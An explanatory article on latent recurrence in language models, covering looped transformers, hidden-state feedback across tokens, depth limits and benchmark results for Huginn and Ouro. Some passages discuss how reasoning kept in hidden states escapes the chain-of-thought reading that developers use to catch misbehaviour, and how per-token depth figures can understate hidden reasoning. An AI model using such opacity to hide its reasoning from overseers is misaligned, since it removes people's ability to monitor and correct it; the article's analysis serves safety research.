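# Latent recurrence and the limit on computation per token in frontier language models

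## Depth per token, chains of thought and the two kinds of recurrence

Latent recurrence is a family of language model designs in which the network feeds its internal numbers back into itself for more computation, without first turning them into text. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture of almost all current language models. A standard transformer applies the same fixed number of processing steps to every word it produces. When a problem needs more steps, the model writes out intermediate results, called the chain of thought, and continues from them.

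Writing everything down is slow because each word requires a full run of the network. But it also lets developers read the model's reasoning, a benefit nobody designed. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), OpenAI has credited this kind of reading with catching misbehaviour in a model during training. "Neuralese" is the informal word for reasoning that stays in the network's internal numbers, where no one can simply read it.

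### From one token to the next

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the network looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised vector of the same length. The vector passed from one layer to the next is called the hidden state. In the original transformer, the hidden state had 512 numbers and the stack had six layers. Today's largest models probably have around 100 layers, though their developers seldom publish the figure.

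A layer has two main parts, a feed-forward part that works on each token separately and attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of each vector. A mask keeps every token from drawing on later ones.

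After the last layer, an output matrix W converts the final hidden state h into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax(Wh) turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, called the sampled token, from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token is added, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache holds one row of keys and one row of values per token for every layer, so it grows with the text.

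Per-token depth is the number of sequential layer applications between reading a token and producing the next. In a standard transformer it equals the number of layers, so a comma gets the same depth as the decisive digit of a calculation. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, trace this constant depth to the fixed stack, which cannot pass a hard token through the layers again. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, regard uniform depth as a basic inefficiency, since tokens that require very different amounts of reasoning get nearly the same computing budget.

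### How writing adds depth

Some problems consist of steps that must be done in order. In repeated squaring, for example, each step squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by some fixed number, and the next step does the same to that remainder. Suppose a model needs five layers for each squaring. With 100 layers it can finish twenty in one forward pass, and a wider network would gain little, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. To reach forty, the model writes the twentieth result as text. The next passes read that result at layer 1 and can use all 100 layers for the following twenty.

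*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves the general point. Without a chain of thought, transformers of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can compute. With T steps of chain of thought, they can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. This second result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In the paper's experiments, though, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on repeated squaring and similar tasks, most of all in models with few layers.

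A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can thus chain up to 100,000 layer applications. Hao and colleagues point out that most tokens in a reasoning chain serve fluency and contribute little to the reasoning, so the useful chain is shorter.

The ceiling applies only if the chain passes through text. Information passes from one forward pass to the next through the sampled token and the KV cache. The token enters at the bottom of the stack, so every layer can work on it. The cache holds far more information, but *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) explains that whatever a layer has computed for earlier tokens can be read only by the layers above it.

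If a result first appears in the output of layer 90 of a 100-layer transformer, layers 91 to 100 can read it through the cache at the next token, but those ten layers could already use it at the old token. The longest chain of steps the model can take without writing out an intermediate result is therefore 100 layers, however many tokens it processes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) concludes from this that text is a transformer's only route from later layers back to earlier ones. An experiment by Pfau and colleagues, described by Hao and colleagues, is consistent with this. Filler tokens such as dots, which give a model extra passes without handing on any content, helped on problems that split into parallel parts, but they do not extend what the model can compute in the way that a real chain of thought does.

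### Two ways to feed hidden states back

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times within one token. Recurrent depth is another name for this. The blog Astral Codex Ten works through a small case, a transformer with four layers. In the ordinary version the hidden state goes through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then becomes a prediction. In the looped version the output of layer 3 returns to layer 2, and the pair runs three times in all:

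1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model has weights for four layers but applies eight. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives effective depth as the number of fixed layers plus the number of loops times the number of looped layers, which here is 2 + 3 × 2 = 8.

Like an ordinary eight-layer transformer, this model takes in a token, runs eight steps and outputs a token. The two are not equally capable, because eight separate layers can hold twice as much learned material, whereas the loop repeats the same operations. Looping can add a lot of depth without adding weights. Huginn, the research model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has only eight layers, but when its middle block of four runs 32 times, the hidden state passes through 132 layer steps.

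Recurrence across tokens instead joins the end of one token's computation to the start of the next. The plainest example is Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues tested on the small model GPT-2. In an ordinary model, the final hidden state at position t goes to the output matrix, the software samples a token, and the embedding of that token enters layer 1 at position t + 1. Only the choice of token carries over from the hidden state by this route. Coconut skips the sampling and feeds the final hidden state itself into layer 1 at position t + 1 in place of the embedding. That state passes up the whole stack, with attention to earlier positions as usual, and the new final hidden state enters layer 1 at position t + 2. One special marker switches this mode on, and another returns the model to ordinary text.

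A 100-layer model that takes 1,000 latent steps applies 100,000 layers in sequence, as many as a 1,000-token written chain of thought allows, but it writes no text along the way.

A model can also produce text while feeding its hidden states back into itself. The full-bandwidth transformer uses a learned gate to mix the previous token's final hidden state into the embedding of the newly sampled token, and *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also feeds back the outputs of individual parts of layers. Such a model still produces a token at every step, but information can now return from the last layer to the first without passing through the token. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written mostly at the safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) therefore count the depth of such models along the hidden path, and the text the models produce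 doesn't lower the count.

The recurrent neural networks that preceded transformers are a milder case. Their blocks pass a state from each token to the next within the same layer, and never back to an earlier layer. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, the longest unwritten path therefore grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. For 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 1,100 steps, compared with 100,000 for Coconut.

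Terms vary in the literature. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) calls looping "vertical" recurrence. It uses "horizontal" recurrence for methods that carry a state along the sequence, largely as a form of memory, which is not the same as recurrence across tokens as described here.

### What "abandoning fixed depth" can mean

The phrase can refer to three different outcomes. The table shows each for a hypothetical 100-layer model that runs for 1,000 tokens.

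| Design | Layer applications per token | Longest unwritten chain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100 | 100 |
| Larger fixed depth: whole stack runs twice | 200 | 200 |
| Variable depth under a cap: stack runs one to four times | 100 to 400 | 400 |
| Growth with the sequence: final hidden state enters the next token | 100 | 100,000 |

A larger fixed depth changes the least. The developer picks a number of loops, and the model runs that many for every token. Sheffield and colleagues note that a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice and keep roughly the same depth. They worry that developers could easily go further, since extra loops need no extra weights. They estimate that even doubling the depth would match years of growth at the pace of ordinary models.

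Variable depth under a cap dates back to the first looped models. The Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues estimates a probability of stopping for each token at each step. Once a token halts, its state stays fixed until all the others have halted or the model reaches a maximum number of steps. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, the model averaged 2.3 steps when an answer needed one fact from the story, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 for three. Many later models dropped the halting mechanism, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

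An average of this kind is of limited use for estimating how much a model could compute unseen. Sheffield and colleagues think the maximum depth in actual use is the most important number. The operator can sometimes choose that maximum. For example, Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with randomly varying loop counts so that the operator could raise the count later without retraining.

The cap in both designs holds only if the first loop at a new token cannot read what the last loop stored in the KV cache for an earlier token. Otherwise, hidden states could return to the start of the loop at every token, and the unwritten chain would lengthen with the text. This matters in practice because sharing cache entries between loops saves memory, and Geiping and colleagues list it among the advantages of their architecture. A LessWrong post of September 2026, which Sheffield and colleagues cite,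 warns that recurrent cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument.

With recurrence across tokens (the last row of the table), the architecture limits the unwritten chain only by the length of the sequence. A developer can set a lower limit, as Hao and colleagues did when they fixed the number of hidden steps in advance. Per-token depth is misleading here because it stays at 100 however long the chain gets. A developer could truthfully report that each forward pass is no deeper than before, even if the unwritten chain had become a thousand times longer.

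### A short history

In 2016 Graves proposed letting a recurrent network decide how many steps to spend on each input. The Universal Transformer brought this idea to transformers in 2018, using one shared block instead of a stack of distinct layers. Around 2023 interest was mainly theoretical. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), Yang and colleagues showed at that time that looped transformers could match standard ones at learning tasks from examples in the prompt, with less than a tenth of the parameters. In 2025 the looped models Huginn and Ouro applied the design to general language modelling, and Ouro had the usual pre-training, instruction tuning and training on human feedback. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists more than ten further variants. The first report of use in a frontier model came on 1 September 2026, when The Information, citing an anonymous source, wrote that OpenAI's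 GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny this but said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4, its 2023 model. A week later the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka still treated the architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). If Pachocki's figure covers every path of computation that does not pass through written tokens, Astra is one of the capped designs and passes no hidden states back to the first layer from one token to the next.

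## The efficiency case for reasoning in hidden states instead of text

Each loop adds computation for every token the model handles. Supporters of latent recurrence give four main reasons why this can be worthwhile: text carries less information than hidden states, written tokens take a lot of computation to generate, repeating layers adds no new weights, and ordinary transformers lose track of facts that keep changing. There are objections to all four, and written reasoning has strengths that hidden states lack.

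### How much fits through a token

A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, and it carries that much only if every token is equally likely. In ordinary prose the next token is often nearly certain, in which case it carries far less.

A hidden state is much larger than a text token. Zhu and colleagues compare a token of about 15 bits with a state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, which takes up 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as many. According to the essay *Reflections on Neuralese*, a model loses almost all the information in its last layer when it turns that layer's output into probabilities and samples one token.

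Reasoning in hidden states could be shorter than reasoning in text, because one hidden state might hold several intermediate results that a written chain has to list one after another. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, a state that never commits to one word can also, in principle, represent several possible next steps at once. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) give some support for the view that written chains are long because each token carries little information. They prove that, in a simplified model of how much information attention can gather in one pass, deciding whether a string of n digits has more ones than zeros takes a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to n. They prove the same for two other tasks, including deciding whether two points in a network are connected. The frontier reasoning models they tested also wrote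 chains that grew roughly in line with the input, and failed when limited to shorter ones.

But the factor of 2,700 is a poor guide to what a model would gain. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of software tools for AI agents, measures capacity by counting only distinct messages. A sequence of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V then has a capacity of n log₂ V bits, and m hidden vectors have a capacity of m · d · log₂ B bits, where d is the effective number of dimensions and B is the number of distinguishable values in each. If a state has 100 effective dimensions and the next layer can distinguish four values in each, the capacity is 200 bits, or about 11 tokens. Even 18 dimensions with two values each would have more capacity than a single token. The paper adds that the information an agent can use in practice depends on how well one network encodes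 it and how well the other reads it.

Much of what sampling discards may be useless. If a step of a calculation yields 7, the token "7" holds everything the next step needs. Some of the other information also remains available, because higher layers can still read earlier results through the KV cache.

A chain of thought may be long-winded because the model writes too much like a person, rather than because it reasons in tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that a model can get the efficiency gains of latent reasoning while still working entirely in discrete tokens.

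### What a loop costs

Suppose a model runs F layers once per token and R layers r times per token. Each token then takes F + rR layer applications, and T tokens take T(F + rR). Without loops, r is 1 and the total is T(F + R). A repeated layer takes as much arithmetic as a new one. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses the same formula with weights in place of layers and counts about two operations for each use of a weight.

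A 100-layer model that runs 50 of its layers three times and the rest once performs 50 + 3 × 50 = 200 layer applications per token, twice as many as an ordinary 100-layer model. The ordinary model needs 100,000 layer applications to write 1,000 tokens, and the looped model can write 500 tokens with the same number.

Both models perform the same 100,000 layer applications in sequence, so at equal compute the loops add no depth over the whole chain. The looped model has to compress its progress into a token every 200 layer applications instead of every 100, so each token has to advance the solution about twice as far to match the other model.

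When the prompt is long, the looped model has to shorten its chain by more to avoid using extra compute, because the loops run on the prompt too. With a prompt of 500 tokens and a chain of 1,000, the ordinary model uses 150,000 layer applications. The looped model can process only 750 tokens with that many, and the prompt takes up 500 of them. So it has to solve the problem with a chain of 250 tokens, a quarter of the original length.

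In theory, loops can replace written tokens one for one. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, construct looped transformers that simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. With L loops, their transformer writes 1/L as many tokens and needs a context 1/L as long. If each loop runs the whole network, the number of layer applications stays the same, so the saving comes from the shorter context. But they choose the weights by hand, and there is no guarantee that training would find them.

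Existing looped models have so far used more computation than ordinary models and given better answers. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compares Ouro, which has 2.6 billion weights and runs four loops, with two ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Ouro needed 6.75 times as much computation per token as the 1.7-billion-weight model and 2.63 times as much as the 4-billion-weight one, despite having fewer weights than the latter. It did much better on problems in the style of AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. The paper calls this a trade-off between compute and accuracy, not a pure gain in efficiency. To match the larger Qwen model's total computation, Ouro would have to finish in about 38% as many tokens.

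### Depth without new weights

The looped model in the example stores 100 layers, while an ordinary model of the same depth stores 200. This helps most on a device with little memory, such as a phone, where the model's size is fixed in advance and it can't gain depth by adding parameters.

Looping also works better for some problems that repeat the same operation, such as squaring a number several times. An ordinary transformer's layers don't share weights, so each group of layers that squares a number has to learn squaring separately. A looped model can learn the operation once and apply it in every loop.

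Saving memory matters less to a developer with a large data centre, where one copy of the weights serves many users at once and each user's share of the memory is small. Repeating a layer takes as much arithmetic as adding a new one, and a new layer can learn something different. Schwethelm and colleagues found that a looped model with 410 million weights predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a better trade-off in *Truncate or Not?*, where using only two loops reduced the number of weights by 27% and increased training compute by 8%. But the formula they fitted to nearly 600 training runs still favours a model without loops when compute is the only constraint.

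### Keeping track of things that change

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) that the standard design has a deeper flaw that more weights would not fix. They study state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date picture of a situation as new information comes in. A chess position is a state in this sense, and so is what each character in a novel knows. They write state tracking as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the new state s_t depends on the old state s_{t−1} and the latest input x_t.

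Suppose a 100-layer model needs ten layers to work out the state of a story after each sentence. At later tokens, only layers above the tenth can use the state after the first sentence, so the state after the second is ready around layer 20 and the state after the third around layer 30. After ten updates, the model has no layers left for another. Long before that, the lower layers are processing new words without access to the current state.

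The paper illustrates this with a chatbot conversation about a man called Fred, who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as if he were going to a river bank. When then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues connect the mistake with an earlier experiment on Gemma2-9B, a smaller Google model, in which the right meaning of "bank" emerged only in the deep layers. When the model processed the next question, its shallow layers were still working with the ambiguous word. In another example, Gemini 3 Fast was asked to pick a number and respond to guesses with "higher" or "lower". Its answers implied that the number was below 41, and later that it was above 70.

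A chain of thought gets around the limit on computation per token by writing the state out as text. Mozer and colleagues call this "a cop out" for everyday inferences. People don't need to remind themselves in words which sense of "bank" they mean, and writing such things down uses up context. A model also normally writes nothing while it reads a prompt, so it has to reconstruct afterwards whatever changed over a long document.

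How much this matters depends on how often a shortcut exists. To find out whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a model can combine pairs of digits in the first layer, combine those pairs into fours in the second, and so on, instead of going through the digits in order. Ten layers are enough for 1,024 digits. Merrill and Sabharwal, whose proof the paper cites, showed that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for a large family of pattern-checking problems on strings of length n. Mozer and colleagues reply that a solution can exist without training ever finding it. But they grant that transformers often manage by looking up the relevant fact in the context when they need it, and that newer models make the bank mistake much less often. Nobody knows a shortcut of this kind for repeated squaring.

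The argument from Mozer and colleagues supports only recurrence across tokens. A looped transformer still moves the state upwards with every update, so twice the depth would allow twenty updates in the example instead of ten. Mozer and colleagues say that looping within a token doesn't make indefinite tracking possible. That requires recurrence across tokens, which prevents the developer from processing all the tokens of a training text in parallel. If GPT-6 Astra only repeats layers within a token, it has gained depth but still has the flaw they describe.

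### What text does well

Human writing contains many worked solutions, proofs and explanations, and a model learns to reason in steps by learning to predict them. No comparable collection of hidden states exists, so methods that replace written steps with hidden ones tend to rely on text during training. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) lists several ways to teach a model what its hidden steps should contain. Some use the text of each step as the target, and others use the hidden states of a second model that has read the written reasoning. Coconut starts with written chains and gradually replaces them with hidden states. Without this gradual schedule, it did no better than a model that answers at once.

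This advantage of text is largest in pre-training, where the model learns by predicting existing documents. It shrinks as developers shift spending to reinforcement learning, where a model can be rewarded for a correct final answer whether it reasons in text or in hidden states.

Text also stops small errors from building up. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, describe sampling as a reset. If noise shifts the final hidden state slightly but "7" remains the most likely token, the model writes "7" and the noise is gone. A model that passes the hidden state itself to the next step passes on the noise too. In their analysis the expected squared error after M steps is

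dσ² · (1 − L^{2M}) / (1 − L²)

where d is the number of dimensions, σ² is the variance of the noise that each step adds to each dimension, and L measures how much one step can stretch a small difference between two states. With L = 1.1, the error after 50 steps is about 66,000 times the error of a single step. With L = 0.9, it levels off at about five times. So drift is mainly a danger in networks that amplify small differences.

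The proof that text is immune to noise covers only noise too weak to change the chosen token. If the model writes a wrong digit, the digit stays in the context and later steps build on it, unless the model notices. Still, the reset matters in practice and helps explain why Coconut did worse than written chains on arithmetic. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on theorem proving, reports a small experiment, with only two random seeds, that is consistent with this. When the model passed its state between steps as continuous vectors, later steps could not read it reliably, and the model had to tie the state to discrete symbols. Looped transformers are less exposed to noise because they write a token after every forward pass, so the noise can grow for only a few loops.

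Because sampling is random, a developer can also run the same problem several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain is right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of five chains is right about 68% of the time. The gain is usually smaller because chains from one model tend to make the same mistakes. Coconut makes no random choices during its hidden steps, so running it again repeats those steps unless the developer adds noise. A looped model that also writes out its reasoning can still benefit from sampling several chains.

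### What theory can settle

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, ask which problems each method can solve in a given number of steps. They represent a calculation as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow passes a result to the next operation. A written chain works through the nodes one by one, so the number of tokens grows with the size of the graph. A looped transformer, or a model like Coconut, can process all the nodes at one level together, so the number of iterations grows only with the depth of the graph. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, which can be done in ten rounds.

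The hidden method needs a bigger network because it has to handle all the partial results of a round at once. Xu and Sato show that, with such a network, log^k n hidden iterations (for an input of size n) are enough to solve every problem in TC^k, the class of problems that circuits of about the same depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates. The same number of written steps covers only problems in TC^{k−1}, the class for shallower circuits. Hidden reasoning can therefore solve strictly more problems in this many steps if the two classes differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. With enough tokens, a written chain can solve the same problems.

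For estimating how many solutions a problem has, however, a written chain of thought has the advantage. The standard method is to try random candidates and count how many work. A chain of thought can do this because the model samples its tokens, whereas hidden steps without sampling always give the same result. Xu and Sato show that some counting problems can be solved with a written chain but not with hidden steps alone. This result also depends on an unproven assumption, that randomness helps with such problems, and it doesn't apply to a looped model that also writes a chain of thought.

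In experiments, a looped transformer evaluated arithmetic expressions with 99.4% accuracy after four loops, while a written chain of reasoning reached 82.5% after 64 steps. The written chain did better on edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another, with 94.8% accuracy after 64 steps compared with 90.7% for the looped transformer after eight loops.

These figures compare unequal amounts of computation. Each loop processes the whole input again, while a written step processes one new token and reads the rest from the KV cache. On an input of 1,000 tokens, six loops would process 6,000 positions, and a written chain of 64 steps would process 1,064. Xu and Sato defend the comparison on grounds of speed, arguing that reading from the cache leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so a loop can take about as long as a written step even though it does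 far more computation.

### What an extra loop has to be worth

For a developer, the choice depends partly on how much an extra loop helps compared with extra layers that have their own weights. If they helped equally, looping would give the benefits of a deeper model without the extra storage. Schwethelm and colleagues estimated that a loop gave roughly half the benefit of a new block in their basic setup, though the figure changed with the design and the training method.

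In the 100-layer example, running the 50 looped layers once more over a chain of 1,000 tokens takes 50,000 layer applications. The ordinary model could write 500 more tokens with the same computation. The extra loop is worth adding only if it improves the answer more than those tokens would.

This rate is harder to estimate because it changes as the developer adds loops or tokens. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds diminishing returns from additional loops, and the thousandth token of a chain probably helps less than the tenth. The best mix may therefore include both loops and written reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that one extra loop was the best setting for its model and that the two methods appeared to complement each other. The rate also depends on the task, since hidden steps suit problems that split into parallel parts and written steps suit long exact calculations.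 Developers also can't infer the rate from how well a model predicts text. On mathematical word problems, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences between looped and ordinary models, and they leave the link to reasoning open.

Raschka notes that a model with more recurrent passes may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but that making the model larger would have the same effect.

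## Looping layers within one token

Researchers have trained looped transformers with up to eight billion weights to test whether repeating layers can match a larger model. They often trained ordinary models of the same size or depth for comparison. The looped models differ mainly in which layers they repeat and what input the loop receives on each pass.

### One token's path through the loop

Huginn, the model that Geiping and colleagues trained, has three parts. Two entry layers turn the embedding x of each token into a vector e. A block of four layers then runs r times and updates a hidden state s. Finally, two exit layers and the output matrix turn the last state into probabilities p for the next token:

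e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}) for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

P stands for the entry layers, R for the repeated block and C for the exit layers. Each loop first joins the old state and e, each 5,280 numbers long, into one vector of 10,560 numbers. A learned matrix shrinks this vector back to 5,280 numbers, and the four layers of R process the result, drawing on earlier tokens through attention. Their output is the new state. The starting state s_0 is random noise, which is meant to teach the loop to reach the same result from any starting point.

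The block receives the vector e again at every loop so that it always has access to the input. Geiping and colleagues compare this to numerical optimisation. A program that fits a line to a set of points starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it, checking it against the points at every step. If the program used the points only once, later steps would have nothing to correct the guess against.

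The loop sits in the middle because one repeated block is a more natural substitute for a transformer's middle layers than for its first and last layers. According to studies that Geiping and colleagues cite, the middle layers of an ordinary trained transformer are largely interchangeable, while the first and last layers do noticeably different work.

Ouro has a simpler design, with no separate entry or exit layers. It runs the whole stack of an ordinary transformer four times. The first pass starts from the token embedding, and each later pass starts only from the previous pass's output. The model applies the output matrix only after the fourth pass.

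The developer also has to choose r, the number of loops. Ouro's developers chose four. Geiping and colleagues instead drew r at random for each small batch of training text, with an average of about 32 and occasional much larger values. This trains the block to give usable output after few loops as well as many.

### Huginn: more from the same weights

Huginn has 3.5 billion weights, of which about 1.5 billion are in the entry and exit layers, 1.5 billion in the repeated block and 0.5 billion in the embeddings. With 32 loops, each token therefore takes as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 50 billion weights. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics, using 4,096 graphics chips of the American supercomputer Frontier.

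On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Huginn solved 35% to 42%, depending on how strictly the software read the answers. OLMo-7B, an open model with twice as many weights and three times as much training data, solved 6% to 7%. An improved version of OLMo-7B solved 29%, and its successor, OLMo 2, solved 62% to 66%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Huginn scored 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while OLMo 2 scored 61%.

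These models differ in their data as well as their design, so Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin of Huginn that ran the block only once. After 180 billion tokens each, Huginn solved 9% to 10% of GSM8K and the twin about 2%. This is good evidence that looping improves performance with the same stored weights. It doesn't show that looping works better than adding layers, because the twin used only 3.5 billion weights per token and Huginn used 50 billion, counting repeated use. A fair test would need an ordinary model that does the same amount of arithmetic, but the researchers had enough computing time for only one large run.

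Huginn depends heavily on its loop. When it ran the block only once, it solved no GSM8K problems, and its one-pass scores on most tests barely changed between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens. Nearly all of its improvement over that period came from repeated passes.

The number of useful loops depended on the prompt. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt held no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the extra loops to process its context. In another test, each science question came with a relevant fact. This raised Huginn's score from 38% to 49% and OLMo 2's from 46% to 53%, which halved the gap between them. Huginn had fewer facts stored than OLMo 2 but made good use of the ones it received.

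### Ouro: fewer weights, but not less arithmetic

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as were used for Huginn. The smaller model has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. With four loops, the models apply 96 and 192 layers per token, respectively.

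The researchers claim that Ouro matches ordinary models with two to three times as many weights. The 1.4-billion-weight version solved 79% of GSM8K, compared with 73% for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion weights. The 2.6-billion-weight version scored 75% on MMLU, compared with 77% for Qwen3-8B. It also solved 91% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 62% for Qwen3-8B.

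Looping saves storage, but the Ouro models do more arithmetic per token than the Qwen models they roughly match. Counting repeats, the smaller Ouro uses 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 billion weights per token, 40% more than its Qwen counterpart, and the larger uses 10.4 billion, 30% more. Part of Ouro's lead on MATH500 may also come from its training data, because the later stages were rich in mathematics and included questions with worked solutions. The lead shrinks or disappears once the models write out their reasoning. On the 2025 AIME competition, the larger Ouro solved 50% of the problems, Qwen3-4B 51% and Qwen3-8B 67%.

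Looping didn't help Ouro's design store more facts. Zhu and colleagues trained small models, with and without loops, to memorise made-up biographies of between 20,000 and 500,000 people, each with a birth date, university, employer and other details. Both kinds of model stored about two bits per weight. The smaller Ouro's MMLU scores are consistent with this. Going from one loop to four raised its accuracy from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics, but only from 36% to 39% on global facts.

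Loops helped a great deal with combining what a model already knows. In one test, small models had to immediately evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with 24 operations, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The table compares the accuracy of models that each apply 12 layers per token with that of models that run the same stored layers only once.

| Stored layers | Run once | Looped to 12 layer applications |
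|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% (six loops) |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% (four loops) |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% (two loops) |
| 12 | 34.8% | not needed |

Three layers run four times did far better than twelve separate layers with the same amount of arithmetic. Twelve separate layers could in principle do everything the looped ones do, so the looped model's advantage is in learning. As with repeated squaring, it has to learn the procedure only once. The task suits loops unusually well, though, because it repeats one kind of operation and needs few stored facts.

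Ouro performed worse when it ran more loops than it was trained with. The smaller version scored 67% on MMLU with four loops and 64% with eight. The larger version, after further training to write out its reasoning, fell from 65% to 39% on the 2024 AIME. Schwethelm and colleagues report that Parcae, another looped model, also stopped improving at about the average number of loops used in its training. So operators can't count on getting more reasoning from a finished model by adding loops. Developers who want more useful loops have to train the model with them, but Ouro's developers cut the number from eight to four because training with eight was unstable.

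Reinforcement learning also didn't significantly improve Ouro. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to text-generation software, which is designed for every token to take the same path through the network, while Ouro can stop early on some tokens. When they fixed the number of loops at four, training ran normally but the scores still didn't improve. They suggest that models this small may have had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning.

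After each loop, a small added component in Ouro, the exit gate, estimates the probability that the model should stop there. The model stops once the total probability of having stopped passes a threshold that the operator sets. If the gate gives 0.3 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the total after two loops is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so with a threshold of 0.6 the token gets two loops. Training tends to push the gate towards always using the maximum number of loops, so Zhu and colleagues add a term that rewards spreading the probability over several loop counts. With the gate, Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% using four loops on every token. Geiping and colleagues made Huginn stop early without a gate, by ending the loops when the predicted probabilities barely changed from one loop to the next. This lowered its score in a test of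 conversation quality only from 5.63 to 5.56.

### Can a loop replace a layer?

Schwethelm and colleagues designed their scaling study around what they call an iso-depth comparison, which separates the value of looping from the value of added depth. Every model in their main set applies 20 layers per token, including two entry and two exit layers. The other 16 applications come from 16 separate layers, 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. At a given width, meaning the length of the hidden state, all four versions do nearly the same amount of arithmetic, but the looped ones store fewer weights.

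They trained 116 models of different widths at six levels of computation. For each one they measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. To compare the models they adapted the Chinchilla law, a standard formula for how loss falls as a model grows:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

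Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. Schwethelm and colleagues replaced N with an effective number of weights:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ · N_rec

N_once is the number of weights that run once per token, and N_rec is the number in the repeated block. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. If φ were 1, a block that ran four times would count as four separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

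The table applies this to the four versions. The last column gives how much higher each looped model's loss was than the ordinary model's when both were the best size for their computing budget.

| Middle layers | Weights stored, compared with 16 separate layers | Value of the repeated block, in blocks | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 run once | 100% | 1 | none |
| 8 run twice | 61% | 1.4 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
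| 4 run four times | 41% | 1.9 | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| 2 run eight times | 31% | 2.6 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

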